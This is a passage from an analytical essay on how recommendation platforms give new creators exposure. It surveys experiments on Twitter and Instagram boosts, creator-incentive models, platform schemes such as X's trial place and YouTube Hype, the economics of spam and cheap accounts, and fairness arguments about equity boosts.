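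Hu and colleagues measured all these outcomes while the boost was running, so the results don't show whether any of the gains lasted. They also didn't measure whether the boosted videos made the feed worse for viewers.

### Who responded on Twitter

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) looked at what users did after a boost had ended. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter took 1.6 million randomly chosen users and multiplied the ranking scores of all their tweets by 16. Another 3.2 million users served as the control group. Users couldn't yet see how many people had viewed a tweet, so they could notice the boost only through its effects, such as extra likes, replies and retweets.

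Boosted users averaged 724 engagements during the two weeks, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so the sixteenfold boost did almost nothing for the typical user. It might lift a tweet from 300th place to 100th, where few people would see it.

In the two weeks after the boost, the boosted users spent 1.0% more time on Twitter than the control group, posted 1.7% more tweets, and gave 1.9% more likes, replies and retweets.

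Mummalaneni and colleagues then estimated that one additional engagement led users to spend an average of 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the average was more than two minutes. These users tended to have somewhat more followers but to use Twitter on fewer days, and their median account was 5.5 years old, compared with 3.6 years for everyone else. New users were about twice as common in this group as among other users, but still made up only 4% of it. The results are therefore more relevant to bringing back users who have become less active than to keeping new ones.

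The estimate of 8.4 extra seconds on Twitter per engagement does not apply to every engagement in a large boost. At that rate, the average gain of 456 engagements would have added 64 minutes, but boosted users spent only six more minutes on Twitter. A simpler estimate, which gives most weight to the users who gained the most engagement, is 0.8 seconds per engagement. The estimates may differ because a user's first few likes matter far more than the thousandth. If so, that is another reason to spread a boost widely.

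The researchers also compared ways of choosing whom to help. Twitter was then trying to increase engagement for low-activity users. The researchers estimate that one additional engagement for each of the least active 1% would add 6,100 minutes in total, compared with about 115,000 for the most responsive 1%. This difference is probably overstated, because they used the same estimates to select the responsive users and to predict the gain, and so tended to select users whose response the model had overestimated by chance.

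### A first job and a first audience

A first chance can also have lasting effects in a labour market. In an experiment described in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired inexperienced online workers and published feedback on their work, which improved their later prospects.

Workers with no record face a problem like Ana's. The first employer to hire one takes a risk, while later employers benefit from the resulting review, so each employer has reason to wait for someone else to go first. A platform can solve this problem more easily because it controls the whole feed and benefits from what it learns by trying out a new account.

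But a boost doesn't always leave a useful record. Everyone who is hired gets a chance to do the job, whereas the median boosted Twitter user received no more engagement than the median user in the control group. Employers can also read and judge a review, while Ana's record helps her only if the ranking model learns from it. The record may even hurt her if the platform showed her video to the wrong people.

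### Promising exposure in advance

The Twitter experiment tested a boost that users did not know was coming. If a platform promised exposure in advance, creators might put more work into a video before posting it. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models this choice. A creator chooses the engagement rate μ that a video will have, and a higher rate takes more effort. The platform guarantees the video q impressions. If it gets enough engagements from them, it graduates and gets H more impressions. Without any extra payments, the creator's expected payoff is

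αμ[q + H × P(μ)] − c(μ)

where α is the creator's share of the revenue from each engagement, P(μ) is the probability of graduating and c(μ) is the cost of the effort. The guarantee rewards effort even if the video fails to graduate. The prospect of graduating adds a strong incentive only if better work noticeably improves the odds.

Suppose the platform guarantees Ana 100 impressions, and she could raise her engagement rate from 3% to 6%. If she needs 5 engagements to graduate, the improvement raises her chance of graduating from 18% to 72%. If she needs only one, her chance rises from 95% to almost 100%, so she has little reason to improve. If she needs 15, she will almost certainly fail either way. Nguyen suggests a threshold that about 30% to 70% of entrants pass. A one-time payment at graduation can strengthen the incentive further, which helps when creators receive only a small share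 of the revenue.

Nguyen also proves that a fixed number of guaranteed impressions encourages the most effort when the platform gives them as early as possible. The probability of graduating depends on how many impressions the video gets, not when it gets them, but creators value early rewards more than late ones. If Ana discounts the future by 5% a day, 100 impressions spread evenly over ten days are worth about as much to her as 80 on the first day.

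The proof assumes that viewers react independently, that nobody fakes engagement, and that the creator chooses quality once, before release. The last assumption matters for newcomers, who often learn from each video they make. If reactions to Ana's first video help her improve the second, she might gain more from a guarantee spread over several videos.

### When better ranking leads to fewer posts

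Creators also decide how often to post. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model this as a contest for a fixed amount of attention. A creator's share of a viewer's attention is

xᵢe^(βwᵢ) / Σₖ xₖe^(βwₖ)

where xᵢ is the number of posts by creator i, wᵢ is how well they suit the viewer, and β is how strongly the platform favours the best matches. Creators weigh the attention they expect against the cost of posting.

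The researchers prove that when all viewers have the same tastes, a higher β always makes them more satisfied with what they see. Beyond some point, however, it also reduces the total number of posts. Suppose only Velo and Ana compete, viewers rate Velo's videos 0.8 and Ana's 0.6, and the cost of making a video equals the value of 5% of the available attention.

| Ranking advantage of each Velo video | Velo's share of attention | Videos by each creator | Average rating of what viewers see |
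|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 3 times | 75% | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 times | 90% | 1.8 | 0.78 |

As the ranking becomes stricter, Ana posts less because she has little to gain, and Velo posts less because Ana is no longer much competition.

The model assumes that creators stick to one topic and one level of quality. It also uses the number of posts to measure the platform's long-term health. That measure is reasonable if viewers are running out of good things to watch, but much less so if the trials are already full of easily made AI video. The model supports some exploration to keep creators posting, but a platform would have to know the value of an additional post to decide how much.

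### The Instagram Reels experiment

Creators may also respond by changing what they post about. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* that creators crowd into popular topics because they can't see which viewers are poorly served. In one simulation with five creators and five viewers, the creators adjusted their content in small steps and kept any change that raised their reward. Two creators ended up competing for a viewer whose tastes were midway between those of the others, while two other viewers had nobody making what they wanted. When the platform halved the reward for serving the viewer in the middle, creators moved towards the neglected viewers.

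The researchers tested a related idea for three weeks on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed. Normally, the platform could show users only the 1% of new videos that seemed most relevant to them. The test relaxed this limit for groups of users whose like rates were low compared with their own recent averages. The aim was to show creators that there was demand by letting new videos reach more of these users.

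Likes per impression rose by 1.13% and impressions of new videos by 0.76%. The effect on creators was tiny. The number of creators active on a given day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the effect rose from −0.2% in the first week to +0.48% in the third, which could be a growing response or noise.

Yao and colleagues say the results indicate that many creators made more targeted videos. But they report no direct measure of how the videos changed, and better matching of existing videos could also explain the extra likes. The test is therefore stronger evidence that looser matching can help some viewers than that it motivates new creators.

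### From a small trial to a general policy

Viewers have limited time, so most of the extra impressions one creator gets would otherwise have gone to other creators. This loss is hard to detect in a trial on a few creators because it is spread across the whole platform. The creator experiment that Hu and colleagues analysed involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic. Such a trial can accurately measure the effect of boosting a few creators and still overstate the effect of boosting every small creator.

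Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that multiplying everyone's score by 16 would leave the order of tweets unchanged. Boosting only small creators would have an effect, but those creators would compete with one another as well as with established accounts.

The table shows how the effect might shrink, assuming that exposure is proportional to ranking weight and that creators' output responds to gains and losses in exposure at the rate found in the trial.

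| Boosted accounts' share of impressions beforehand | Their exposure | Their output | Other accounts' exposure | Other accounts' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 3.7 times | +5.9% | No change | No change |
| 20% | 2.4 times | +3.9% | −35% | −1.9% |
| 50% | 1.6 times | +2.0% | −57% | −3.6% |
| 100% | No change | No change | – | – |

In the second row, the total number of videos could still rise because there are so many small creators. But established accounts, whose videos people watch most, would post less. They might also cut back by more than the table shows, because some depend on the income.

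In their paper on creator output, Yao and colleagues report that sending more traffic to popular creators on Instagram often made smaller ones less engaged, although a nondisclosure agreement prevents them from giving details. A boost for newcomers could similarly discourage established creators.

Extra activity by boosted users offsets little of this. On Twitter, each engagement a user received led that user to give about 0.1 more engagements to others. Even if every recipient responded the same way, the whole chain would add only about 0.11 engagements for each original one.

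The Reels experiment partly avoided the problem by splitting creators as well as users, much as Su and colleagues split videos. Each of its two closed groups had 3% of creators and 3% of users, so one creator's gain at another's expense did not count as an overall gain. The small effect on creators doesn't prove that a stronger boost would fail, since impressions of new videos rose by less than 1%. A similar design with a large boost for all small creators would test a general policy much better than another trial on a few of them.

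### When the boost ends

If Ana gets 3.7 times her usual exposure and the boost then stops, her views will fall by 73% unless she keeps some of the new audience. She may have gained followers, and the platform will have more data on who likes her videos. In Google's test of reserved places, described earlier, many videos succeeded after they graduated. But the test tracked videos, not creators, and a creator with one successful video may still struggle with the next.

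The Twitter experiment is the best evidence on how creators behave after a boost ends. Over the next two weeks, the boosted users still posted slightly more than the control group. The researchers can't fully rule out that new followers caused this, rather than the earlier engagement. They also did not report whether the effect was fading by the end of the two weeks.

A sudden drop might be more discouraging today because Twitter began showing view counts in late 2022. Ana would see her audience shrink and might conclude that her videos had got worse. Despite the two-week gain on Twitter, some newcomers might still give up sooner after losing a boost than if they had never had one.

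A platform could test whether extra exposure helps newcomers stay by boosting a random group of new accounts, then ending the boost abruptly for half of them and gradually for the other half. Six months later, it could compare the share of each group still posting with the share among new accounts that never had a boost.

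## What platforms do for new accounts, and how it is abused

Several large platforms say they help smaller creators reach people who don't follow them. Ana, who joined last week and has twelve followers, would have too few followers for some of these schemes. The schemes that would accept her are hard to protect from spammers, because they can open new accounts as easily as she did.

### X's trial place

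X occasionally moves a post from a smaller account into the middle of the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code required the author to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post to have fewer than 1,000 impressions. The system could raise one such post per feed to a score near those of the posts in 15th and 16th place, but only if retrieval had already selected it as a candidate for that feed.

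An X user who went through the early December code puts the limit at 50,000 followers. X may have raised it in the meantime, or one of the two readers, who both used AI to go through the code, may have made a mistake. The README that X published in May doesn't mention the placement, so the only source for the higher limit is this user's reading of the code.

By that reading, a post can get the trial place only during its first two hours or first 200 views, and only in the feeds of people who read its language. Replies and reposts don't qualify. Early likes help decide which post gets the place.

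The limit matters a lot to Ana because Velo, with 40,000 followers, exceeds the August limit but not the December one. At the rates assumed earlier, Velo's video reaches 200 views in about six minutes and has about 20 likes by then, while Ana's probably has none. Velo then drops out. An account with 2,000 followers competes with her for longer, because at the same rates it needs two hours to reach 200 views and collects likes the whole time.

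The place gives a post modest visibility. The 16th item in a list gets about 11% of the weight of the first, according to the approximation of click rates used in a simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Neither reading of the code shows how many posts get the place or how those posts perform afterwards.

### YouTube, Instagram and TikTok

YouTube's Hype lets viewers vote for recent videos from smaller channels. When YouTube extended it to 39 countries in 2025, a channel needed between 500 and 500,000 subscribers, and the video had to be less than a week old. Each viewer could hype three videos a week. Smaller channels got more points per hype, and a leaderboard in each country showed the 100 videos with the most points.

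YouTube said that in the first four weeks of tests in Brazil, Turkey and Taiwan, viewers gave more than 5 million hypes to over 50,000 channels. That is about 100 hypes per channel, but it doesn't show how many views they brought. Hype depends on people who have already found the video, so it helps a channel with some loyal viewers more than one with none.

Instagram's trial reels, which began in December 2024, are short videos that Instagram first shows only to people who don't follow the creator. If a reel does well within 72 hours, Instagram can share it with followers too. At launch, a creator needed a professional account with at least 1,000 followers. Instagram later reported that 40% of creators who used trial reels began posting reels more often, and that 80% of those creators reached more non-followers. The figures have no control group to compare against, so they don't show that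 the trials caused either increase. Creators who try a new tool may already be growing, and anyone who posts more reels will probably reach more people.

Trial reels mostly help established creators, by letting them test unusual videos without annoying their followers. Instagram's other change, announced in April 2024, was more relevant to newcomers. The company acknowledged that its ranking had given large accounts and aggregators (accounts that mainly repost other people's work) more reach than smaller creators of original posts. It said it would show each eligible post to a small audience, whether or not those people followed the author, and then show the best-performing posts to more people. The announcement included no measurements of the effect.

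TikTok has long presented its whole feed as open to newcomers. In a 2020 explanation of its recommendations, it said that neither an account's follower count nor its record of successful videos was a "direct factor", though accounts with more followers would still tend to get more views. Both could still affect recommendations indirectly, through the feedback loop. TikTok did not promise new accounts any particular number of views.

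| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they get | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's trial place | Authors under 1,000 followers (August reading) or 50,000 (December reading) | A chance of one place near the middle of a feed | None known |
| YouTube's Hype | Channels with 500 to 500,000 subscribers | Viewers' votes count for more if the channel is smaller | Number of votes and channels |
| Instagram's trial reels | Professional accounts with 1,000 or more followers (at launch) | A first audience of non-followers | Company figures, no control group |
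| Instagram's 2024 change | Every post eligible for recommendation | A small first audience that grows with results | None known |
| TikTok's feed | Every post eligible for recommendation | No direct use of follower counts | None known |

Ana's following is too small for Hype and would have been too small for trial reels at launch. Such minimums are an easy way to limit spam, because a spammer has to build or buy a following for each account, but they also exclude the people who most need a first audience.

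### Small, new and original

These schemes use different tests, and an account can easily pass one and fail another.

| Account | New? | Small? | Original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who joined last week and films her own repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A potter with 300 followers after ten years | No | Yes | Yes |
| A film star who joined yesterday and has 2 million followers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A week-old account that reposts Velo's videos | Yes | Yes | No |

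X's rule depends on the account's size and the post's age, so it treats the potter the same as Ana. That may be reasonable if the potter never had a fair trial. But if X has already shown the potter's work to thousands of people and few of them liked it, X learns little from another trial, and the extra exposure is closer to an equity boost.

A test of account age would accept the film star, who needs no help, and reject the potter. It would also be easy to get around. If the rule favours older accounts, spammers can open accounts and wait until they are old enough, or buy old ones. Originality differs from both because it depends on what someone posts, so a large company can qualify as original while a newcomer who posts only other people's videos does not.

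### What a guarantee is worth to a spammer

Suppose a platform guarantees every new account 500 impressions, and a spammer can make $2 per thousand impressions, perhaps by sending people to a shop. Each account then brings in $1, so the spammer profits if opening an account and filling it with posts costs less than $1.

Accounts are often much cheaper. Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number, and online sellers rent out numbers just long enough to receive a verification code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched by University of Cambridge researchers in 2025, tracks these sellers' prices and put the average at about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok. At $0.10 each, a spammer spends $1,000 to open 10,000 accounts. If each account earns $1 from 500 impressions, the spammer takes in $10,000 and viewers are shown spam 5 million times.

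Some accounts will not survive long enough to get their impressions. If the platform catches a fraction d of them in time, the profit per account is

Profit = (1 − d) × g × v/1,000 − c

where g is the number of guaranteed impressions, v is the value of a thousand impressions and c is the cost of an account. With g = 500, v = $2 and c = $0.10, the platform has to catch more than 90% of the accounts to make the scheme unprofitable. The table shows how other changes affect the profit.

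| Scheme | Income per account | Cost per account | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 impressions, no defences | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Platform catches 80% in time | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 50 impressions, then 450 more for the 10% of accounts that do well | $0.19 | $0.10 | $0.09 |
| 50 impressions only | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.00 |
| 500 impressions, $1 joining fee | $1.00 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |

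The result depends heavily on v, which is an invented figure. New accounts usually can't earn money from the platform itself, because programmes that share advertising revenue tend to require an established audience. The impressions may therefore be worth almost nothing to someone with nothing to sell, but they could be worth $20 per thousand to an investment scammer. At that value, every row in the table shows a profit.

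A view guarantee for each post is easier to exploit than one for each account, because a spammer can use it repeatedly without opening another account. The lowest guarantee ShareChat tested was 80 views per post, which would be worth $0.16 at the same price of $2 per 1,000 views. One account that posts 20 times would bring in $3.20.

Posts compete for X's trial place, and a spammer can try to influence that competition with fake likes. According to the December reading, a post's first like and its 32nd each open another route by which strangers can find it. At $0.10 per account, 32 accounts cost $3.20, and a spammer can reuse them on the next post. In 2020, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence spent €300 on fake engagement across five platforms and received about 9,700 likes and 323,000 views, along with comments and shares. Nearly all of this engagement was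 still there four weeks later.

Rules that outsiders can read are easier to exploit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* names this as a potential risk of publishing ranking code. A spammer who knows that a post has two hours to compete will time fake likes to arrive within those two hours. Ana also benefits from knowing the rule, but much less, because she has only one account.

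Staff can misuse boosts that are kept secret. Forbes reported in 2023 that TikTok staff could "heat" a video, pushing it into feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for about 1–2% of daily views. Forbes also reported that employees had sometimes misused the tool, in one case to boost a spouse's account. A fixed rule at least prevents employees from choosing who gets a boost.

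### Why distrusting newcomers can make sense

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a more general form of this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many people meet in random pairs each round, and newcomers replace those who leave. Everyone can see each name's history, but anyone can freely drop a name and return under a new one. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well if they cooperate but each does better by cheating the other. The table shows example payoffs.

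| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

If people could not change their names, others could punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them later. This doesn't work when anyone can freely take a new name. If everyone cooperates with newcomers, a person who cheats and then changes names gets 2 points in every round, compared with 1 for someone honest, so cooperation soon collapses.

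Friedman and Resnick show that a convention of "paying your dues" can preserve most of it. Players with a good record cheat newcomers, who accept this and cooperate anyway. This gives the newcomers a good record, so others then cooperate with them. With the payoffs above, a cheat gains 1 in the current round but returns as a newcomer, and then gets −1 instead of 1 when paired with an established player. The later loss of 2 outweighs the gain unless the cheat values the next round less than half as much as the current one.

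The dues deter cheating because someone who keeps changing names faces them every time, while an honest person faces them only once. But they still hurt honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players are newcomers, 18% of pairs consist of a newcomer and an established player. Each of those pairs earns a total of 1 instead of 2, so the group earns about 9% less than it would with full cooperation.

The paper's main theorem is that no stable arrangement can do significantly better than this if the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes. A group that never made mistakes could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheated, but in a large group where people do make them, someone would trigger the threat almost immediately.

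Ranking new accounts low burdens spammers more than newcomers who keep their accounts. Ana has a small audience for a while, but a spammer who keeps losing accounts has to start again with a small audience each time. This gives a platform a reason to hold newcomers back even if its predictions about them are correct on average.

The game differs from a feed in two ways. In the game, people can judge a newcomer only by name, whereas X can examine Ana's video before anyone sees it. The game is also about people who choose whether to behave well, while X has to find out which posts are good even when everybody behaves. Dues deter spammers, except those whose software can run thousands of quiet accounts for months at almost no cost. Dues also prevent X from learning about Ana.

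Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to treat newcomers better. One is an entry fee, which makes every new name expensive, so people can trust newcomers from the start. But it excludes people for whom joining is worth less than the fee. In 2023, X introduced a similar fee, charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, like and reply. That would be just enough to wipe out the profit in the spam example. But a dollar is worth much more to some honest newcomers than to others, and many people give up when a site asks for a payment card. A deposit that the platform returns after a few months of good behaviour would cost honest newcomers less, though they would still need the card.

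The other remedy is a free name that a person can't replace. Friedman and Resnick describe how a trusted intermediary could issue such names without learning which one belongs to whom. Ana proves who she is to the intermediary and sends it an encrypted name. The intermediary records that she has received her one name for this site and signs the encrypted name without being able to read it. Ana then removes the encryption, which leaves the signature intact, and shows the signed name to the site. The signature shows that the name belongs to someone who has only one, without revealing who that is.

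### AI-generated uploads

The cost of an account includes the cost of its posts. Until recently, original video was expensive to make, so spammers who wanted to fill thousands of accounts usually had to copy existing videos. AI-generated video removes much of that cost.

The music streaming service Deezer says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, October 2026). In January 2025, it reported about 10,000 a day, or 10% of uploads. If Deezer guaranteed each new track 500 plays, AI-generated tracks would now receive nearly 45 million plays a day.

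This music makes up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, partly because listeners rarely choose it and partly because Deezer keeps it out of its recommendations. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that they were faked to collect royalties. This suggests that many uploaders never needed real listeners. A guaranteed audience would be a bonus for them, and they could easily rig a trial that depends on plays, because they already have the means to fake them.

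The two sets of figures imply that total uploads have not quite doubled, rising from about 100,000 a day to somewhat under 180,000. In the toy model by Zou and Xu described earlier, trials kept working well until uploads had tripled. Their model concerns video, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large share of AI-generated uploads does not by itself make trials useless.

The evidence for video is less direct. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short videos) it was shown. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. This result comes from one feed and depends on the Kapwing staff's judgment of which videos were AI-generated. It also covers what YouTube showed, whereas Deezer's figure covers what people uploaded.

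Kapwing also checked 15,000 of the most popular channels around the world and found 278 that consisted entirely of low-quality AI-generated video. Together they had about 63 billion views. Fake views may account for some of that, but probably not all. A trial that measures only engagement would let through some AI-generated video that many people would call spam, because enough viewers watch it.

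### Filters for strangers' posts

Platforms usually screen posts for spam before they run a trial. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, some of the stricter filters X applies to strangers' posts are designed to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means flagging more legitimate posts.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 new accounts belong to spammers. A mild filter that catches 80% of spammers and wrongly blocks 1% of honest accounts would let 60 spammers through and block 7 honest accounts. A strict filter that catches 95% but wrongly blocks 5% would let only 15 spammers through, but it would block 35 honest accounts. If the filter wrongly blocks Velo, its followers can still see its videos, but if it blocks Ana, she has almost no audience left.

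Some filters also favor large accounts. According to the December reading of X's code, X attaches 30-day spam labels to some replies, such as those sent within seconds of a stranger's post, but exempts replies from large accounts. Until that week's release, the exemption for normal conversation did not cover your answer to someone who had replied to you, unless that person had typed your name. X could therefore have labelled as spam the answers of a newcomer who eagerly followed the standard audience-building advice to reply to every comment.

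### Identity checks

Requiring a phone number stops very little spam when numbers cost ten cents each, though prices vary by country. The Cambridge index put the average price at $0.26 for an American number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. A platform that trusted only expensive numbers would make the $2 scheme unprofitable, but it would also penalise people who live where numbers are cheap.

Official documents are much harder to fake in bulk, but requiring them would deny a first audience to people with no official proof of identity, who numbered about 850 million by a 2022 World Bank estimate. It would also exclude many people who have documents but good reasons not to show them, such as dissidents and people hiding from violent former partners.

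*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names. An issuer such as a government gives each person one credential, which proves to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. This would hide the dissident's identity from the website, but a government could still refuse to issue them a credential.

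People could still sell or rent out their credentials. If a spammer earns $2 per thousand impressions, a credential that unlocks one boost of 500 impressions is worth only $1 to them, and few people would sell one for that. A scammer who makes $20 per thousand could offer several dollars, which would tempt more people. Identity checks also don't stop a real person from uploading AI-generated videos all day.

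### Originality rules

YouTube has announced that it will reduce the reach of videos re-uploaded from other creators "without adding anything of your own" (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*). Channels that mainly do this will probably get less distribution. YouTube's existing spam policy counts commentary, educational value and distinctive editing as additions. Instagram's 2024 change included a firmer rule that would remove accounts from recommendations if they had reposted other people's work at least ten times in 30 days.

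Originality rules help Ana directly if larger accounts have been copying her videos. They also remove the easiest way to fill thousands of accounts, which is copying. But they don't catch generated videos that nobody has posted before, so they are a weaker defence now that copying isn't the only easy option.

They can also affect the wrong people. A newcomer who edits clips to explain a football tactic adds something, but a program that compares frames may find little difference from the originals. Someone who collects old public-domain films may provide a useful service without changing them. And if a large account copies Ana's video before the platform has indexed hers, the system may mistake the copy for the original and penalise her. Newcomers rarely have a contact at the company who can correct this, as established creators often do.

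### Limits per person

High posting volume is a problem even when nobody breaks a rule. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips*, reports Adam Mosseri's argument that the accounts that post the most would overrun the feed without ranking, and that businesses and brands post far more than creators do. Mosseri was defending algorithmic ranking in general, but his point applies equally to a scheme that gives every post a trial.

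A platform can limit how many boosted posts each account gets. A limit of one a day would not affect Ana, who posts once a week. The account that posts 20 times would earn $0.16 that day instead of $3.20. The spammer can open more accounts, so the limit works best when accounts cost something.

A limit per person goes further, but the platform has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Without identity checks, it has to guess from devices and internet connections. It may then count two sisters who share a phone, or a class of students on a school network, as one person. The limit also hurts people with two legitimate accounts, such as a teacher who posts lessons in Welsh on one and in English on the other. Professional spammers can rent a separate connection for each account, so guessing tends to catch careless people and poor people first.

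### Small trials that grow with results

Starting every post with a small audience limits what a spammer can get before anyone has reacted. In the earlier table, cutting the first stage to 50 impressions reduced the income from each account by about four fifths. Platforms can do this without checking documents or deciding which accounts count as new. It also works against generated videos, as long as viewers don't like them.

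Small trials also filter out some honest posts, especially those that appeal to few people. Someone who posts in a language that few people on the platform speak may never reach enough viewers who understand it for a fair trial.

Their other weakness is fake engagement, which a platform can largely prevent by counting only reactions from viewers it chose for the trial. If it draws 50 viewers at random from 50 million daily users, a spammer with 10,000 fake accounts has about a 1% chance of getting even one into the group. Real trials choose viewers by interest, so a spammer can improve those odds by having the fake accounts watch cycling videos for a few weeks, but this makes each account more expensive.

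The rule would be stricter than X's, which lets early likes influence who gets the trial place, according to the December reading. A small drawback for Ana is that if her twelve followers like her video because they are her friends, their likes would no longer help it reach anyone else.

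## Should new accounts get more exposure than their predicted appeal earns?

Correcting a model's errors and running well-designed trials can both gain at least as much engagement as they lose, so few people object to them in principle. The dispute is over equity boosts, which give newcomers more exposure than either measure would justify. People who want more exposure for newcomers usually appeal to fairness, discovery or competition. These are good reasons, but mostly for better predictions and trials, and it isn't obvious that they also justify an equity boost.

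### Equal chances

Jaoua and colleagues compare creators to people with regular jobs, since creators' income depends on the recommender. They think creators of similar quality should get similar engagement. John Rawls similarly argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever they start in society.

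X's formula meets a weaker standard, because it treats everyone alike and has no term for an account's size. But early luck compounds, so two equally good accounts can still end up with very different audiences. Predicted appeal may also depend little on the post itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2016 study in which models predicted retweets from a tweet's content and its author's record. The best model explained no more than half of the variation in retweets and was hardly more accurate than one that ignored the content. Today's models analyze content much better, but they still have no record to use when predicting the appeal of Ana's posts.

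Equal chances can still produce unequal audiences. Jaoua and colleagues describe a perfectly fair procedure for their simulated platform, which shows the creators to viewers in every possible order. This is impossible in practice, since 14 creators would need 87 billion viewers, but the best creator would gain every viewer as a follower, the second-best half of them and the third-best a third. With 100 creators, the best would hold about 19% of all follows. Someone who cares about equal chances therefore has no reason to object to a large gap in itself.

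This argument supports correcting predictions and giving new accounts a fair trial. If the trial shows that Ana's video is as good as Velo's, an accurate ranking will score them equally. If her video proves less appealing, she has no further claim under Rawls's principle. Velo may still get much more exposure for being slightly better, but the remedy for that is a rule linking exposure to merit for accounts of any age.

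### Discovery as a public good

Everyone benefits when a viewer discovers a good new video, but some viewers have to sit through the bad ones. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) analyses this problem for recommendation sites. In the paper's model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two options of unknown value. Each user wants the best result for themselves, while the site's operator wants the best average result for all users.

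In their example, the familiar option is worth anything from −1 to 5 and the other anything from −5 to 5, with all values equally likely. The first user picks the familiar one, which is better on average. If the site publishes the result, the second user will try the other option only if the result was below 0, a one-in-six chance. Suppose the site instead keeps the result private and recommends the other option whenever the result was 1 or less. A user who gets this recommendation expects 0 on average from either option, so has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that the second user tries the other option to one in three.

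In this model, the number of people who explore at a loss has a fixed limit, however many users there are. When results vary by chance, as likes do, more people have to explore, but they make up a smaller share of a larger audience. In the procedure Kremer and colleagues propose, one test group is about 14% of a million users but only 2% of a billion.

Che and Hörner reach a similar conclusion about new products. In their best design, the site recommends a product to some users more strongly than the evidence warrants. It starts these extra recommendations slowly and stops them once the product seems unlikely enough to be good. Nguyen, by contrast, advises giving guaranteed impressions as early as possible. Che and Hörner's site starts slowly because its users decide whether to believe each recommendation, and they know that the site has little information just after a release. A feed doesn't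 have to persuade Ben to try each video, so Nguyen's advice probably suits it better.

The economist Marko Terviö made a related argument about labour markets in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009). Suppose a football club can hire an experienced manager worth 5 points a season or a novice. One novice in five is worth 8 points and the rest are worth 3, so the average is 4. Over eleven seasons, the experienced manager brings 55 points. If the club instead tries a novice for one season, and returns to the experienced manager if the novice is weak, it gets 60 points on average. But once a novice proves good, rival clubs bid up the novice's salary. The club that ran the trial loses an average of one point in the first season and keeps little of the later gain, so it hires the experienced but mediocre manager.

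Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022) studied four decades of data on football managers in England in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*. More than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired were worse than the average recent novice. For about 40% of the experienced hires, trying a novice instead would have been better in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by a modest 0.1 standard deviations.

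A platform keeps more of the benefit of discovering talent than a football club does, but not all of it, even though it controls the whole feed. If X discovers Ana, she can post the same videos on TikTok the next day. X may therefore run fewer trials than would be best for viewers across all platforms. This is a reason for more exploration than X's own interests would justify, but not for boosting a video whose appeal X already knows.

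### Keeping the door open to competitors

If established accounts are very hard to displace, good creators may never start, and established ones can put in less effort without losing their place. The model by Yao and colleagues described earlier had a similar result. Strauss and colleagues suggest that platforms should promote more of the less popular content, which they think may make being a creator more equitable and sustainable.

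Creators decide whether to start based on what they can expect if their work turns out to be good. A reliable trial improves those prospects a great deal. A lasting boost also attracts people who expect to do badly without one, and their posts take places from newcomers who do better. Strauss and colleagues describe their proposal as exploring more and exploiting less, which fits a trial better than a lasting boost.

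Sometimes a newcomer is good but the platform can't profit from discovering them, perhaps because their topic has a tiny audience. A platform that wants such topics covered might reasonably make an exception and give these creators more exposure than exploration justifies.

### What viewers are owed

Viewers open the app to see things they like, and Ben didn't agree to help strangers build careers. The researcher Renée DiResta argued in 2018 that freedom of speech doesn't include a right to algorithmic amplification. Nikita Bier made a more practical complaint about strangers when he announced X's boost for mutual follows.

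A first reply is that the engagement score only approximates what viewers want. Su and colleagues' results on satisfaction suggest that a feed that departs from the score may serve Ben better. But the score could be flawed without undervaluing newcomers.

A better reply is that Ben already enjoys videos that the feed found by testing them on other users, so it is fair for him to take a turn. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain everyone for a day. Nozick thought that even if you had enjoyed listening for months, you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because you never agreed to the scheme.

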